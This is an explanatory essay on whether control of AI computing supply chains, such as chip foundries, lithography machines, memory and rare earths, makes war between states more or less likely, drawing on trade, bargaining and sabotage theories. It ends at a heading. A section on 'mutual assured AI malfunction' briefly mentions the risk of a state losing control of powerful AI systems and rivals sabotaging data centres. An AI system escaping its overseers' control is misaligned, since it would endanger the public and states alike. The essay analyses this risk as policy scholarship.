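# Does control of computing supply chains cause conflict between states?

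## The computing supply chain and what counts as conflict

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. It comes from specialised chips called accelerators, thousands of which work together in large data centres. A long chain of firms produces these chips, and at some steps one, two or three companies supply almost the whole world. Governments now use this concentration against one another. The United States restricts which chips and chipmaking machines China may buy, and China restricts exports of minerals that other countries' manufacturers need. Scholars of international politics disagree about whether control of the chain will provoke wars or prevent them. It may also mainly change how states compete, with governments using export licences for some purposes that navies once served.

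Compute attracts this attention because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily share and governments can hardly control. Chips sit in large buildings that draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can find them, and their processing power is easy to measure. A government can also keep chips from a buyer by stopping a shipment, but it cannot withhold an algorithm that somebody has already published.

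### From design file to rented accelerator

Nvidia, an American company, designs chips such as Rubin, its 2026 accelerator, but owns no factory to make them. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what a chip should do into a pattern of billions of transistors. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA hold over 85% of the market for this software, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). The software also has to work with the factory's manufacturing process. ABI Research, a market-research firm, notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its partnerships with all three firms in September 2025 to certify its latest design workflows. A new EDA firm would therefore have to win over the manufacturer as well as the chip designers.

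The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC is the largest by a wide margin. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives it 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, a record according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea followed with 5.9% and SMIC of China with 5.4%. Those figures cover simple chips as well as advanced ones. At the advanced end the concentration is greater: Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, puts Taiwan at roughly 60% of the world's foundry capacity but more than 90% of production below 10 nanometres. (The nanometre figures label generations of technology. They no longer measure any particular feature on the chip.)

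TSMC has more competition in advanced chips than the 90% figure suggests. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, and Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, lists an Nvidia accelerator, the Groq 3 LPU, among Samsung's orders. Other firms can therefore make very advanced chips, but there is little idle capacity anywhere to take over TSMC's work. Customers had booked all of TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre capacity in the second quarter, and TechInsights describes a general shortage at the leading edge. Adding capacity is expensive. TSMC alone spent $40.64 billion on plant and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

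TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print its finest patterns. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells them, whereas TSMC itself has competitors in Samsung and Intel. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) notes that ASML relies on two German companies, TRUMPF for light sources and Zeiss for optics, and that the speciality chemicals foundries use come from Japan.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists only three suppliers. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, compared with 64%, 15% and 21% a year earlier. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported the investment bank Bernstein's estimate, based on South Korean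 export statistics, that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter. One reason was a delay in qualifying SK Hynix's newest memory, HBM4, the kind that Rubin uses. But both companies are South Korean, and their joint share rose from 79% to 83% over the year to the second quarter. A customer who falls out with one can turn to the other, but a customer cut off by the South Korean government would have only Micron. China's CXMT had 9% of the market for all dynamic memory in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), but it does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM ranking.

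Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory on a shared base. TSMC does much of this work itself, often on chips it also made. The finished accelerator goes into a server in a data centre, where a cloud company rents it to customers who may be in another country. Wood observes that a few firms dominate the cloud market. Pham and Scholten cite an estimate that the United States holds 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15%, but add that the Federal Reserve regards the data as uncertain.

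All of these steps need raw materials, and here other countries depend on China rather than the reverse. China has 85–90% of the world's capacity for processing rare earths, metals used in the magnets of precision motors and in powders for polishing silicon wafers. It also produces most of the world's gallium and germanium, which some specialised chips need. Refining is a bigger problem than the supply of ore. Wood points out that even minerals mined in Australia, Chile or the Democratic Republic of Congo often go to China for processing.

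The table compares the steps. For most of them, it is easier to describe what makes replacement difficult than to estimate how many years it would take.

| Step | Who dominates it in 2026 | Share and date | What replacement would take | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | China | 85–90% of rare-earth processing (published June 2026) | New refineries elsewhere; for some materials no alternative exists at scale | Wood |
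| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Over 85% together (May 2026) | New tools, and a foundry willing to certify them | Kundojjala and colleagues; ABI Research |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Sole maker (June 2026) | A working Chinese machine no earlier than 2030 | Pham and Scholten |
| Foundry | TSMC | 72.5% of revenue (second quarter 2026) | Tens of billions of dollars per leading-edge plant, and years of accumulated know-how | TrendForce; Wood |
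| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue (second quarter 2026) | A few quarters for one of the three to take business from another; no fourth supplier in the ranking | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | No firm figure | New lines, while AI demand already strains capacity | Wood |
| Data centres | United States | 74% of high-end AI computing power (published June 2026) | Chips first, then buildings and electricity | Pham and Scholten |

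### Why a large share is not yet a chokepoint

Market share shows who sells today, but a government worried about dependence needs to know how quickly, and at what cost, its buyers could find another source or do without if a seller cut them off. This is called substitutability. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain, or a passage on a trade route, that one or a few actors control and that others cannot quickly replace or bypass.

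Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, put the idea into a rough formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. The externality is a cost or benefit to the country that individual firms and military branches leave out of their decisions. For an imported good, it is the national damage from a cut-off, which no firm fully counts when it signs a purchase contract. Nationalization is the degree to which that cost or benefit falls on one country and not on its rivals. The terms are multiplied together, so an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Their example is the M240 machine gun, which infantry platoons cannot do without but most countries can easily build or buy, so nobody gains much leverage by refusing to sell it.

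Substitutes can also appear under pressure. Germany needed nitrates for explosives, and Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply. When the British naval blockade stopped the shipments during the First World War, German industry made synthetic nitrogen instead. Ding and Dafoe cite the judgement that without it Germany might have lost the war much earlier. Chile's share of production was a poor predictor of how long the blockade would take to work.

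A share can also mislead when it covers the wrong set of products. In 1986 the United States declared its whole machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many of those tools were standard models that several countries made, and new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were then reducing American dependence on Japan. The limits held those suppliers back too. Ding and Dafoe think the United States should have looked at narrower products, such as grinders for ceramics, where Japan dominated American imports.

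Sea routes show that substitutability comes in degrees. Ships that avoid the Red Sea and the Suez Canal can sail round Africa, which adds 10 to 15 days and raises freight costs. Oil that normally leaves the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz has nowhere comparable to go, since the Saudi and Emirati pipelines that bypass the strait carry only part of the volume. Europe's dependence on Russian gas, about 40% of the EU's gas imports at its peak, falls somewhere between. Europe did replace much of it after 2022, quickly and at great expense. (Wood gives all three cases, though his own definition of a chokepoint stresses how far a disruption spreads and says less about replacement.)

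By this test, ASML's machines qualify most clearly. TSMC's capacity qualifies as long as advanced production lines are scarce and new plants take years to build. Whether high-bandwidth memory qualifies depends on who cuts off the supply, since no single company controls it but South Korea comes close to doing so.

Lessons from oil are complicated to apply to accelerators. Ding and Dafoe distinguish goods that a country must keep buying from technologies that it acquires once. Oil belongs to the first group, and countries burn so much of it that they can hardly stockpile enough. Accelerators are harder to classify. One delivered last year still works after an embargo, so a ban on new sales mostly slows the growth of computing capacity, and its effect increases as the old chips fall behind. A cloud company, by contrast, can end a rental the same day. These two kinds of cut-off put very different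 pressure on a government deciding how to respond.

### A ladder of conflict

"Conflict" can mean anything from a licensing rule to a world war. Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings, so it helps to distinguish the levels of conflict.

1. Trade restriction: a state limits what its firms may sell or buy abroad. An export control, which forbids a sale or requires a government licence for it, is the usual form for chips.
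2. Economic coercion: a state cuts off trade or services, or threatens to, in order to change another state's behaviour.
3. Covert action and blockade: a state steals, sabotages or hacks without admitting it, or its ships stop traffic to another country.
4. Armed clash: military forces strike or exchange fire, perhaps only once.
5. War: the fighting continues on a large scale. Many statistical studies require at least 1,000 battle deaths.

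Armed conflict here means any use of military force between states, even a single strike. It excludes actions short of military force, though these may be hostile and very damaging.

Economic coercion differs from other trade restrictions in its purpose, which governments do not always declare. A government may keep advanced chips from a rival's military simply to leave that military weaker. The same restriction becomes coercive once the government offers to lift it in return for something. According to Pham and Scholten, China has used its controls on rare earths, mostly as retaliation, both in its general dealings with the United States and in pursuit of unification with Taiwan.

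Acts on the middle rung are the hardest to classify. Covert acts are hard to attribute to a government. In the best-known chip case, Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, was accused of taking designs from Micron. Its Taiwanese partner, United Microelectronics, pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid $60 million, but an American court acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024. Blockades are hard to classify because a navy may stop every ship without firing a shot, yet the UN's definition of aggression includes blockading another state's ports, and a blockade can become an armed clash if a captain refuses to turn back.

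States also skip levels of escalation, or stay at a low level for decades. A government might impose a chip embargo as the first step towards a war, or because it has decided not to fight.

### Five roles for a chokepoint

Control of a chokepoint could affect the likelihood of war in at least five ways, some raising it and others lowering it.

A chokepoint in the supply chain can itself be something states fight to capture. Pham and Scholten cite Japan's seizure of the Indonesian oilfields in the Second World War, when holding the territory meant having the oil. They argue that invading Taiwan would be more attractive to China if TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, because China could then capture the factories and run them. A chokepoint is worth seizing only if it keeps working for its new owner, and an oilfield meets that condition much more easily than a foundry that needs Dutch machines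 and Japanese chemicals.

Denied access can become a grievance, and a state may fight because it cannot get what it needs or because it expects to lose access soon. The standard example is Japan, which got 80% of its oil from the United States before the 1941 US oil embargo. The state with the grievance may not want the chokepoint itself, and may attack somewhere else to make up the loss.

A chokepoint can also restrain a potential attacker, because war would break a supply chain that the attacker depends on. Pham and Scholten make this their main claim. They call the interlocking suppliers a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers overlapped their shields, and argue that the factories would produce nothing if China conquered them. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the lithography machines remotely. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that leaders would weigh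 the loss of chips seriously against their other war aims, and that they still have access to the chips.

A state that controls a chokepoint can use it to coerce other states without fighting. Political scientists call this weaponized interdependence, a state's use of its central position in an economic network to spy on others or cut them off. Frequent use probably weakens dependence as a restraint on war. Pham and Scholten warn that each round of American controls gives China more reason to build its own supply, and a China that no longer needs foreign chip technology has less to lose by attacking Taiwan.

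Finally, a chokepoint can become a target once a war has begun. Ding and Dafoe note that around the First World War the British set fire to oilfields and the Germans torpedoed freighters, each to starve the other's war industry. A belligerent wants to destroy a target, rather than capture it intact as it would a prize. A site's status as a target therefore explains where a belligerent strikes, but not why the war began.

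These roles leave room for a common mistake in discussion of chips, which is to treat evidence that states contest chokepoints as evidence that chokepoints cause war. States clearly do contest them, by restricting exports, subsidising domestic factories and retaliating, but the claim that chokepoints cause war needs much stronger evidence. Russia, for example, sharply reduced gas deliveries to Europe after it had invaded Ukraine, so the struggle over gas that followed cannot have started the war. Rivalry can also lead to both supply cutoffs and war, since governments that expect to fight are the most likely to cut each other off. Showing that a chokepoint caused a war would require evidence that similar rivals without one stayed at peace more often, or that leaders would not have chosen to fight without it.

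## Theories and formal models of dependence and war

Claiming that a chokepoint caused or prevented a war implies that leaders would have chosen differently with a different supply chain. Nobody can observe that other choice, so theorists try to infer it from what leaders want, what they believe about the future and what they can promise one another. Theorists disagree about chips, often because of one assumption that a reader can find and dispute.

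### What a state gives up by fighting

The oldest argument is that trade makes war too expensive. Norman Angell, a British journalist, gave it its best-known form in *The Great Illusion* (1910), arguing that conquest could no longer enrich a modern country because war would wreck the finance and commerce the conqueror depended on. On this view, trade can deter war even between hostile states, as long as their leaders recognize what they would lose.

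Economists call that bill the opportunity cost of war: what a state would lose by fighting that it would have kept in peace. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, define it for a country *n* as

OCW*ₙ* = log C*ₙ*(peace) − log C*ₙ*(war)

where C is the country's real consumption. The difference in logarithms is roughly the share of consumption that war would destroy. For the United States in a war with China, they put it at 14.4% at its peak in 2014. Most of that comes from their assumption that war would cut output by 13%, and trade between the countries adds only about 1.3 points. So on these estimates trade makes a ruinous war about a tenth more ruinous. That could still tip a close decision, but it is a modest effect for an argument that often carries so much weight.

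Trade with neutral countries can lower the economic cost of war, because a country can buy from them what its damaged factories no longer make. But war also disrupts this trade, which raises the cost. Mayer and colleagues assume that war raises trade costs far more between the belligerents than with other countries, so in their model direct dependence on the enemy is the clearest restraint on war.

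The argument implies that China has more reason to avoid war while it relies on foreign accelerators, memory and chipmaking machines, and that the United States has more reason to do so while it relies on Chinese minerals. Each country's reason weakens as substitutes appear, even before its imports fall.

National consumption may also be a poor guide to how leaders value chips. Mayer and colleagues account for the damage that a missing input does to the industries that use it, but their trade data cover whole sectors and don't distinguish an AI accelerator from the controller in a washing machine. A leader who regards AI as decisive for military power would value accelerators at far more than their price.

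### Expecting to be cut off

The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks the opportunity-cost argument focuses too much on present trade. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014), he argues that dependence makes states less likely to go to war if they expect trade to continue, and more likely if they expect to be cut off. He calls this trade expectations theory.

An example with invented numbers shows how a leader's expectations change the value of dependence. Let *q* be the probability the leader assigns to trade continuing, B the gain if it continues and A the cost of adjusting if it stops. The expected value of peaceful dependence is *q*B − (1 − *q*)A. For a heavily dependent state with B = 2 and A = 3, this value falls from 1.5 to −1 when the leader's confidence in continued trade drops from 90% to 40%, even if no shipments have stopped. For a less dependent state with B = A = 0.5,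 it falls only from 0.4 to −0.1, so the same loss of confidence has a larger effect on the more dependent state.

In this theory, whether export controls are tightening matters more than how strict they currently are. If a government tightens its controls every year, the buyer comes to expect further restrictions, so even a minor one could raise the risk of conflict more than the value of the banned goods would suggest. A broad restriction that both sides regard as settled might raise it less. The danger should be greatest while China still needs foreign chip technology but expects to lose access soon. Once China can supply itself, foreign controls no longer threaten it in this way, though it also has less trade to lose in a conflict.

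Cause and effect are hard to separate here. A leader who plans an attack will expect an embargo because of the plan, and suppliers restrict trade with states they already fear. Copeland recognises that these fears reinforce each other. A supplier worried about a rising buyer limits its sales, the buyer becomes more assertive about securing what it needs, and the supplier takes this as grounds for further limits. In that spiral, pessimism about trade may be a real step towards war without being the original cause.

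Instead of going to war, a pessimistic buyer can stockpile, smuggle, subsidise its own producers or offer concessions. Fighting solves the supply problem only if victory would restore the supply, which is easier to imagine for the oil Japan needed in 1941 than for chips made by a foundry.

### Whether conquest would pay

In *Producing Security* (2005), the American political scientist Stephen Brooks observed that multinational companies had spread the production of advanced goods over many countries. A conqueror who takes one country therefore gets only part of the production process, and the firms that own the rest can stop cooperating. Skilled people can leave or work badly, and foreign investors can go elsewhere. Brooks concluded that conquering an advanced economy had become less profitable, and that this made war among the great powers less likely.

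He added that if no country can produce the best military technology alone, a state that cuts itself off from international production, or provokes others into cutting it off, will fall behind. This gives a would-be aggressor a reason for caution before a war starts, regardless of what it might capture later.

Ding and Dafoe connect this work with Stephen Van Evera's idea of a cumulative resource, one that helps its owner protect or acquire other resources. For Van Evera, the value of conquest depends on how useful the resource is for that purpose and how hard it is to extract from the territory. An accelerator factory is very useful but hard to extract, since much of a foundry's value lies in its engineers' experience. Ding and Dafoe cite a similar argument about stealth aircraft by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who hold that the necessary knowledge has built up inside American organisations,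 so a rival could not obtain it by stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers.

This argument supports the view, also found in Pham and Scholten, that China could not simply take over TSMC. But Brooks wrote about production that many firms had spread over many countries. The steps of chip production are also dispersed, but each step is extremely concentrated. This concentration increases what everyone else would lose from a conquest, even though dispersion reduces what the conqueror would gain. A state might also attack to deny a rival its chips without expecting to make any itself.

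The theory also addresses only economic motives. A government that wants Taiwan for national unity or its naval position could accept the destruction of the chip factories. Evidence that conquest would be unprofitable counts against a war for chips, but it is little help in judging whether a war fought for other reasons would spare the factories.

### Coercion through network hubs

If captured factories are worth so little, a state may do better to leave the supply chain intact and use it to pressure others. The leading account of how this works is Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), which describes the world economy as networks in which firms or facilities are the nodes and their dealings are the ties. Farrell and Newman argue that these networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs and spread vulnerability unevenly, whereas earlier writers, notably Robert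 Keohane and Joseph Nye, had expected many centres and fairly even vulnerability. New users join the hub that already has the most users, large producers have lower costs, and central firms learn more because they handle more business. Each advantage attracts more business to the hub.

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. European and American banks founded it in the 1970s, partly to avoid depending on a rival system owned by the bank that became Citibank. It grew from roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. SWIFT had become a private hub itself, and governments later used it in a way its founders had not intended.

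Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use a hub. It can watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Britain could do both before the First World War. So much of the world's trade ran through British finance, insurance and telegraph cables that British planners could see where strategic goods were going and work out how to interrupt them.

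To use a hub against other states, a government needs control of the territory where the hub sits and laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. In payment messaging, the United States and its allies together could both collect information and cut states off. On the internet, the United States could collect information from companies under its jurisdiction, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering that another country be disconnected. This comparison is the best part of the theory because American wealth and military power were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

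Farrell and Newman tested the argument on finance and the internet and mentioned supply chains only in passing, but it carries over to chips fairly well. A supplier of accelerators learns who orders them and where they go, and a cloud company learns who rents computing power, so governments with authority over those firms can potentially learn it too. They can also forbid sales. But the United States has no direct authority over Dutch territory, where ASML builds its machines, or over Taiwanese and South Korean factories. The theory therefore implies that American controls will work best where allies cooperate, and that disputes among the allies matter too.

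Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly, not just market leadership, to control a chokepoint. His examples are the dollar, used in nearly 90% of foreign-exchange transactions, Nvidia's share of more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China's dominance of rare-earth refining. Nvidia's share is the least convincing example on its own, because a buyer refused by Nvidia could turn to AMD, which also designs AI accelerators. But AMD is American too, so the US government has authority over both companies. The control comes from a government's authority over the alternatives, which one company's market share measures only partly.

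In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Farrell and Newman treat the "framework deal" that Washington announced with China that June as the real beginning of an age of weaponized interdependence, because the United States was now experiencing what it had long done to others. This partly supports Keohane and Nye, who had expected vulnerability to run in both directions. But mutual vulnerability did not make coercion pointless, as some had hoped, because each side held something the other needed and was willing to use it.

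The theory of weaponized interdependence explains which states can coerce others and by what means, but not when the coerced state will respond with force. Such coercion could replace war if governments settle disputes by withholding licences and minerals, or it could come before war if the losing side sees no acceptable way out. Distinguishing between these outcomes requires a theory of why bargaining fails.

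### The bargaining range and the commitment problem

James Fearon set out the standard version of the bargaining theory of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war finally produces. A theory of war therefore has to explain why they did not reach that agreement without fighting.

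Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The challenger expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war, so it will accept any settlement that gives it at least that much. The defender also expects 0.4, so it will concede up to 0.6. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement in the bargaining range, where the challenger gets between 0.4 and 0.6, to fighting.

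Dependence widens the range of settlements that both states prefer to war. If losing access to chips raised the challenger's cost of war to 0.3, it would accept as little as 0.2, and the range would stretch from 0.2 to 0.6. Many of the added settlements are bad for the challenger. A government can therefore resent its dependence, and spend heavily to end it, even while that dependence makes war less likely.

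Fearon gave two main reasons why states might miss a deal that both prefer to war. Leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, in which one side cannot trust the other to keep the deal once the balance of power has changed, and no world government will enforce it. This can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon also discussed indivisible stakes but thought them less important, since states can usually compensate each other with something else.

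Chips fit this problem unusually well because they affect future power. Ding and Dafoe identify three reasons why an asset may deserve a government's attention, and they find all three in chips. First, only a few firms can afford the investment and accumulate the experience to stay at the front, so an early lead tends to last. Second, better chips raise productivity in computers, machine tools and robots, and the benefits reach well beyond the chipmaker. Third, a small number of suppliers can cut everyone else off. The first two properties give a state losing access reason to think its position will keep getting worse, and the third gives its rival a way to cause that decline.

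The supplier has a commitment problem too. A buyer may sincerely promise to use accelerators for weather forecasts and shopping, but it cannot easily bind its successors, or even its own army, to that promise. Refusing to sell can then be a sensible precaution by the supplier and a serious threat to the buyer at once. (Verification might make such promises more credible.)

The following case uses invented numbers. A disputed stake is worth 1 now and 4 later, because the technology becomes more valuable. If the challenger fights now, it wins with probability 0.5 and pays a cost of 0.1. The winner keeps the stake in both periods:

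War now = 0.5 × (1 + 4) − 0.1 = 2.4

Now suppose that denial of chips will reduce the challenger's chance of winning a later war to 0.2. The defender could buy peace for the moment by handing over the whole present stake, worth 1. Later, however, it will concede only what the challenger could then expect from fighting, 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.7. So peace is worth at most

1 + (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.7

and the challenger fights. There was plenty to share. The stake is worth 5 over the two periods, and a peaceful split of 2.5 each would have beaten war for both sides. The defender would gladly promise that split today, but the challenger knows that it could break the promise later at little risk.

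Next, suppose that the challenger still trades heavily with the defender, so that a war now would reduce its payoff by 0.9. War is then worth 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6, less than the 1.7 it expects from waiting, so the challenger waits. The table also includes the two cases without denial, in which the challenger's later chance stays at 0.5.

| Later chance of winning | Cost of war now | Value of war now | Most that peace can credibly offer | Result |
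|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.9 | A peaceful deal exists |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 | A peaceful deal exists |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 | The challenger waits |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 | The challenger fights |

Neither ending trade with a challenger nor weakening its prospects causes war alone. The two states can still reach a deal if trade ends while the challenger's prospects remain good, or if its prospects weaken while it would still lose a great deal by going to war. The danger comes from doing both, and a strict export control can lower the target's future strength while also removing a present reason for restraint.

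The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. With a cost of 0.1, the challenger fights only if its later chance of winning falls below 0.375, so a control that reduced that chance from 0.5 to 0.4 would still allow peace. A leaky embargo that the target expects to overcome gives it little reason for preventive war. An effective embargo gives it more reason, which makes it harder to design controls that are both effective and safe.

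Chips are also only part of the trade between large economies. China could lose access to advanced accelerators and still have much to lose from war with its customers. In the example, the cost of war would then fall from 0.9 to a figure well above 0.1, and the result would depend on that figure.

The waiting case is also fragile because it assumes that a later war costs the challenger only 0.1, the trade having ended by then. If the challenger were still dependent, a later war would be worth 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. It could no longer credibly threaten to fight, so the defender would not have to offer it anything, and peace would be worth only the 1 it received at the start. War now, worth 1.6, would again be the better choice. Dependence restrains a state in the present, but if the state expects a rival to exploit its dependence in future, that expectation can push it towards war. This is close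 to Copeland's argument, although here the state fears blackmail, and trade need never be cut off.

### Tariffs and private information

Mayer and colleagues build their model around bluffing, which the worked case leaves out because both sides know all the numbers. They take a dispute between two countries as given and ask whether the leaders will settle it. Each leader knows privately how painful or attractive war would be beyond its economic effects, for reasons such as prestige or domestic politics. Both then announce how much they would lose from war. The leader who announces the larger loss makes a transfer to the other in exchange for peace, equal to half the difference between the two announcements. The transfer could be a concession over territory or resources, or something less tangible such as status.

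This gives each leader a reason to understate the cost of war and so appear harder to frighten. If both understate it too much, the announcements leave no room for agreement, talks collapse and war follows, even though both would have preferred peace. The probability of a peaceful settlement is

s = [(OCW*ₙ* + OCW*ₘ*) / η]²

as long as the sum of the two countries' opportunity costs is smaller than η, the spread of the private information. If the sum is larger, peace is certain. Higher costs of war make talks more likely to succeed because there is more to save by agreeing. The average transfer from country *n* to country *m*, when talks do succeed, is

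(OCW*ₙ* − OCW*ₘ*) / 2

so the country with more to lose pays. This is the same double effect as in the bargaining range. A state that reduces its own dependence makes smaller concessions, and it also makes war more likely.

Mayer and colleagues applied the model to trade data for 1995 to 2020. They estimate that in the mid-1990s China was making concessions worth about 0.2% of American consumption to keep the peace, and that by 2015 these had disappeared as the United States came to rely more on Chinese goods. They infer these concessions from the estimated costs of war and the bargaining rule, not from historical records.

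The paper then simulates decoupling, the deliberate reduction of economic dependence on a rival. In its example, an American tariff raises the cost of trade from China by 25%, which cuts the flow of Chinese goods to about a third of its former level. The probability of settling a dispute peacefully falls from 100%, which is an assumed starting point, to about 97%. That would mean about three more wars in every hundred serious disputes between nuclear powers, a harm that would far outweigh the benefit of easier diplomacy.

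Without geopolitical considerations, the best American tariff in the model is 13%. A country as large as the United States can push down the price of its imports and keep the tariff revenue, so a moderate tariff raises its peacetime consumption. Including the risk of war lowers the best tariff to 8%. The best tariff rises again as war becomes more likely, because reducing the damage from war begins to matter more than avoiding it. But it returns to 13% only if the initial probability of peaceful de-escalation falls below 0.6. Security therefore justifies a higher tariff than ordinary trade economics does only if a government believes that more than four in ten such disputes would end in war.

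None of these percentages applies to chip controls, because a tariff makes the rival's goods more expensive and mainly reduces the importer's own dependence, whereas an export control withholds the exporter's goods and reduces the rival's dependence. To apply the formulas to an export control, suppose that war would cost each country 14.4% of consumption and that peace is only just certain, so η = 28.8. If American controls reduced China's cost of war to 14.0%, the probability of peace would fall to about 97%. The United States would also have to make the concessions, worth 0.2% of consumption, because it would now have more to lose from war than China. A tariff at least strengthens the bargaining position of the country that imposes it, whereas on this logic an export control weakens that position and also makes peace less likely.

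But the calculation omits the main reason for the controls, which is to limit a rival's military strength. Military strength is fixed in the model, so the model includes no commitment problem or preventive war. It also assumes that other countries stay neutral, which poorly fits a supply chain whose critical factories are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Its useful part is the mechanism by which a measure that makes a country safer in a war can also make war more likely.

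### Sabotage instead of war

A state that fears falling behind may be able to damage its rival's AI programme instead of waiting or fighting. This option is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that no great power would calmly let a rival build AI systems strong enough to dominate it, because it would fear defeat if the project succeeded and disaster if the rival lost control of the systems. Rivals would therefore sabotage any such bid, starting with espionage and covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to physical attacks on data centres. Since every government can foresee this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

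A weaker state could plausibly disrupt a leading state's plans without matching its chips. Data centres are conspicuous, and the weaker state could damage them or their power supply. It might also tamper with hardware before it reaches them.

The earlier example shows when a state might choose sabotage. Suppose the challenger faces the later decline to 0.2, and that attempting sabotage lowers its payoff by 0.2 and has an even chance of preventing the decline. Peace is worth up to 2.9 if sabotage succeeds and 1.7 if it fails, so sabotage is worth at most 0.5 × 2.9 + 0.5 × 1.7 − 0.2 = 2.1. For a challenger with much to lose from war, that is better than either fighting (1.6) or waiting (1.7). A challenger with little to lose would still choose open war, which is worth 2.4. Trade dependence might therefore turn a potential war into covert attacks. This calculation excludes retaliation, however,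 and the challenger with much to lose would go back to waiting if it expected retaliation to reduce its payoff by more than 0.4.

Critics doubt that the stand-off would be stable, among them Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). The proposal looks weakest in its comparison with nuclear weapons. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone would recognise, whereas under MAIM they threaten to attack in response to research, which advances gradually and partly in secret. There is no agreed point at which an ordinary training run becomes a bid for dominance. A nervous government might strike a harmless project, or miss a dangerous one because the decisive advance was in algorithms and needed no new building.

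The two kinds of deterrence also differ in timing. A nuclear power whose weapons can survive a first strike can wait, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes, and possibly before the rival disperses its data centres or protects them better. This is the same commitment problem with a shorter deadline. If sabotage works only briefly, it would have to be repeated, and each repetition would give the victim another chance to retaliate with force.

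Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can partly answer these objections. Deterrence requires only enough risk to make a reckless project unattractive, not certainty, and large clusters of accelerators are hard to hide. They also want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to place data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. These measures would help reduce misunderstanding and casualties, but they would not settle how a government tells a forbidden project from a permitted one. Until that is settled, MAIM is more useful for describing why states might be tempted to sabotage rivals' AI projects than as a plan for keeping the peace.

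### What the models cannot show

In the worked case, dependence prevents war under one set of beliefs about the future and encourages it under another, so neither "interdependence brings peace" nor "dependence breeds war" can be true in general. But a model cannot show which beliefs a real leader holds. The result depended on whether the challenger would lose 0.9 or 0.1 from war, and no one has measured the corresponding figure for the Chinese leadership.

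Mayer and colleagues acknowledge the same gap. They treat η, which determines how dangerous a dispute is, as a free parameter and report results for a range of values. They suggest that diplomats and intelligence agencies would ideally supply the estimate. But intelligence agencies can also misjudge a foreign leader's private willingness to fight, which leaders have reason to hide.

A model of how disputes end takes the disputes as given, so it also cannot show whether export controls produce more of them. The effect on war could be worse than any calculation here suggests if chip restrictions create disputes that would not otherwise have arisen, or better if they give governments a way to express hostility without deploying ships.

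The theories about strategic assets and networks do not fill these gaps either. Ding and Dafoe say that nobody can fully test their claim that states gain wealth and power by identifying strategic assets correctly, because too many other things affect the outcome. Farrell and Newman call their case studies a "plausibility probe". Statistical tests can compare many pairs of states, but they require a measure of dependence, and customs records do not show leaders' fears about future export rules.

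## Historical cases: wars over trade routes

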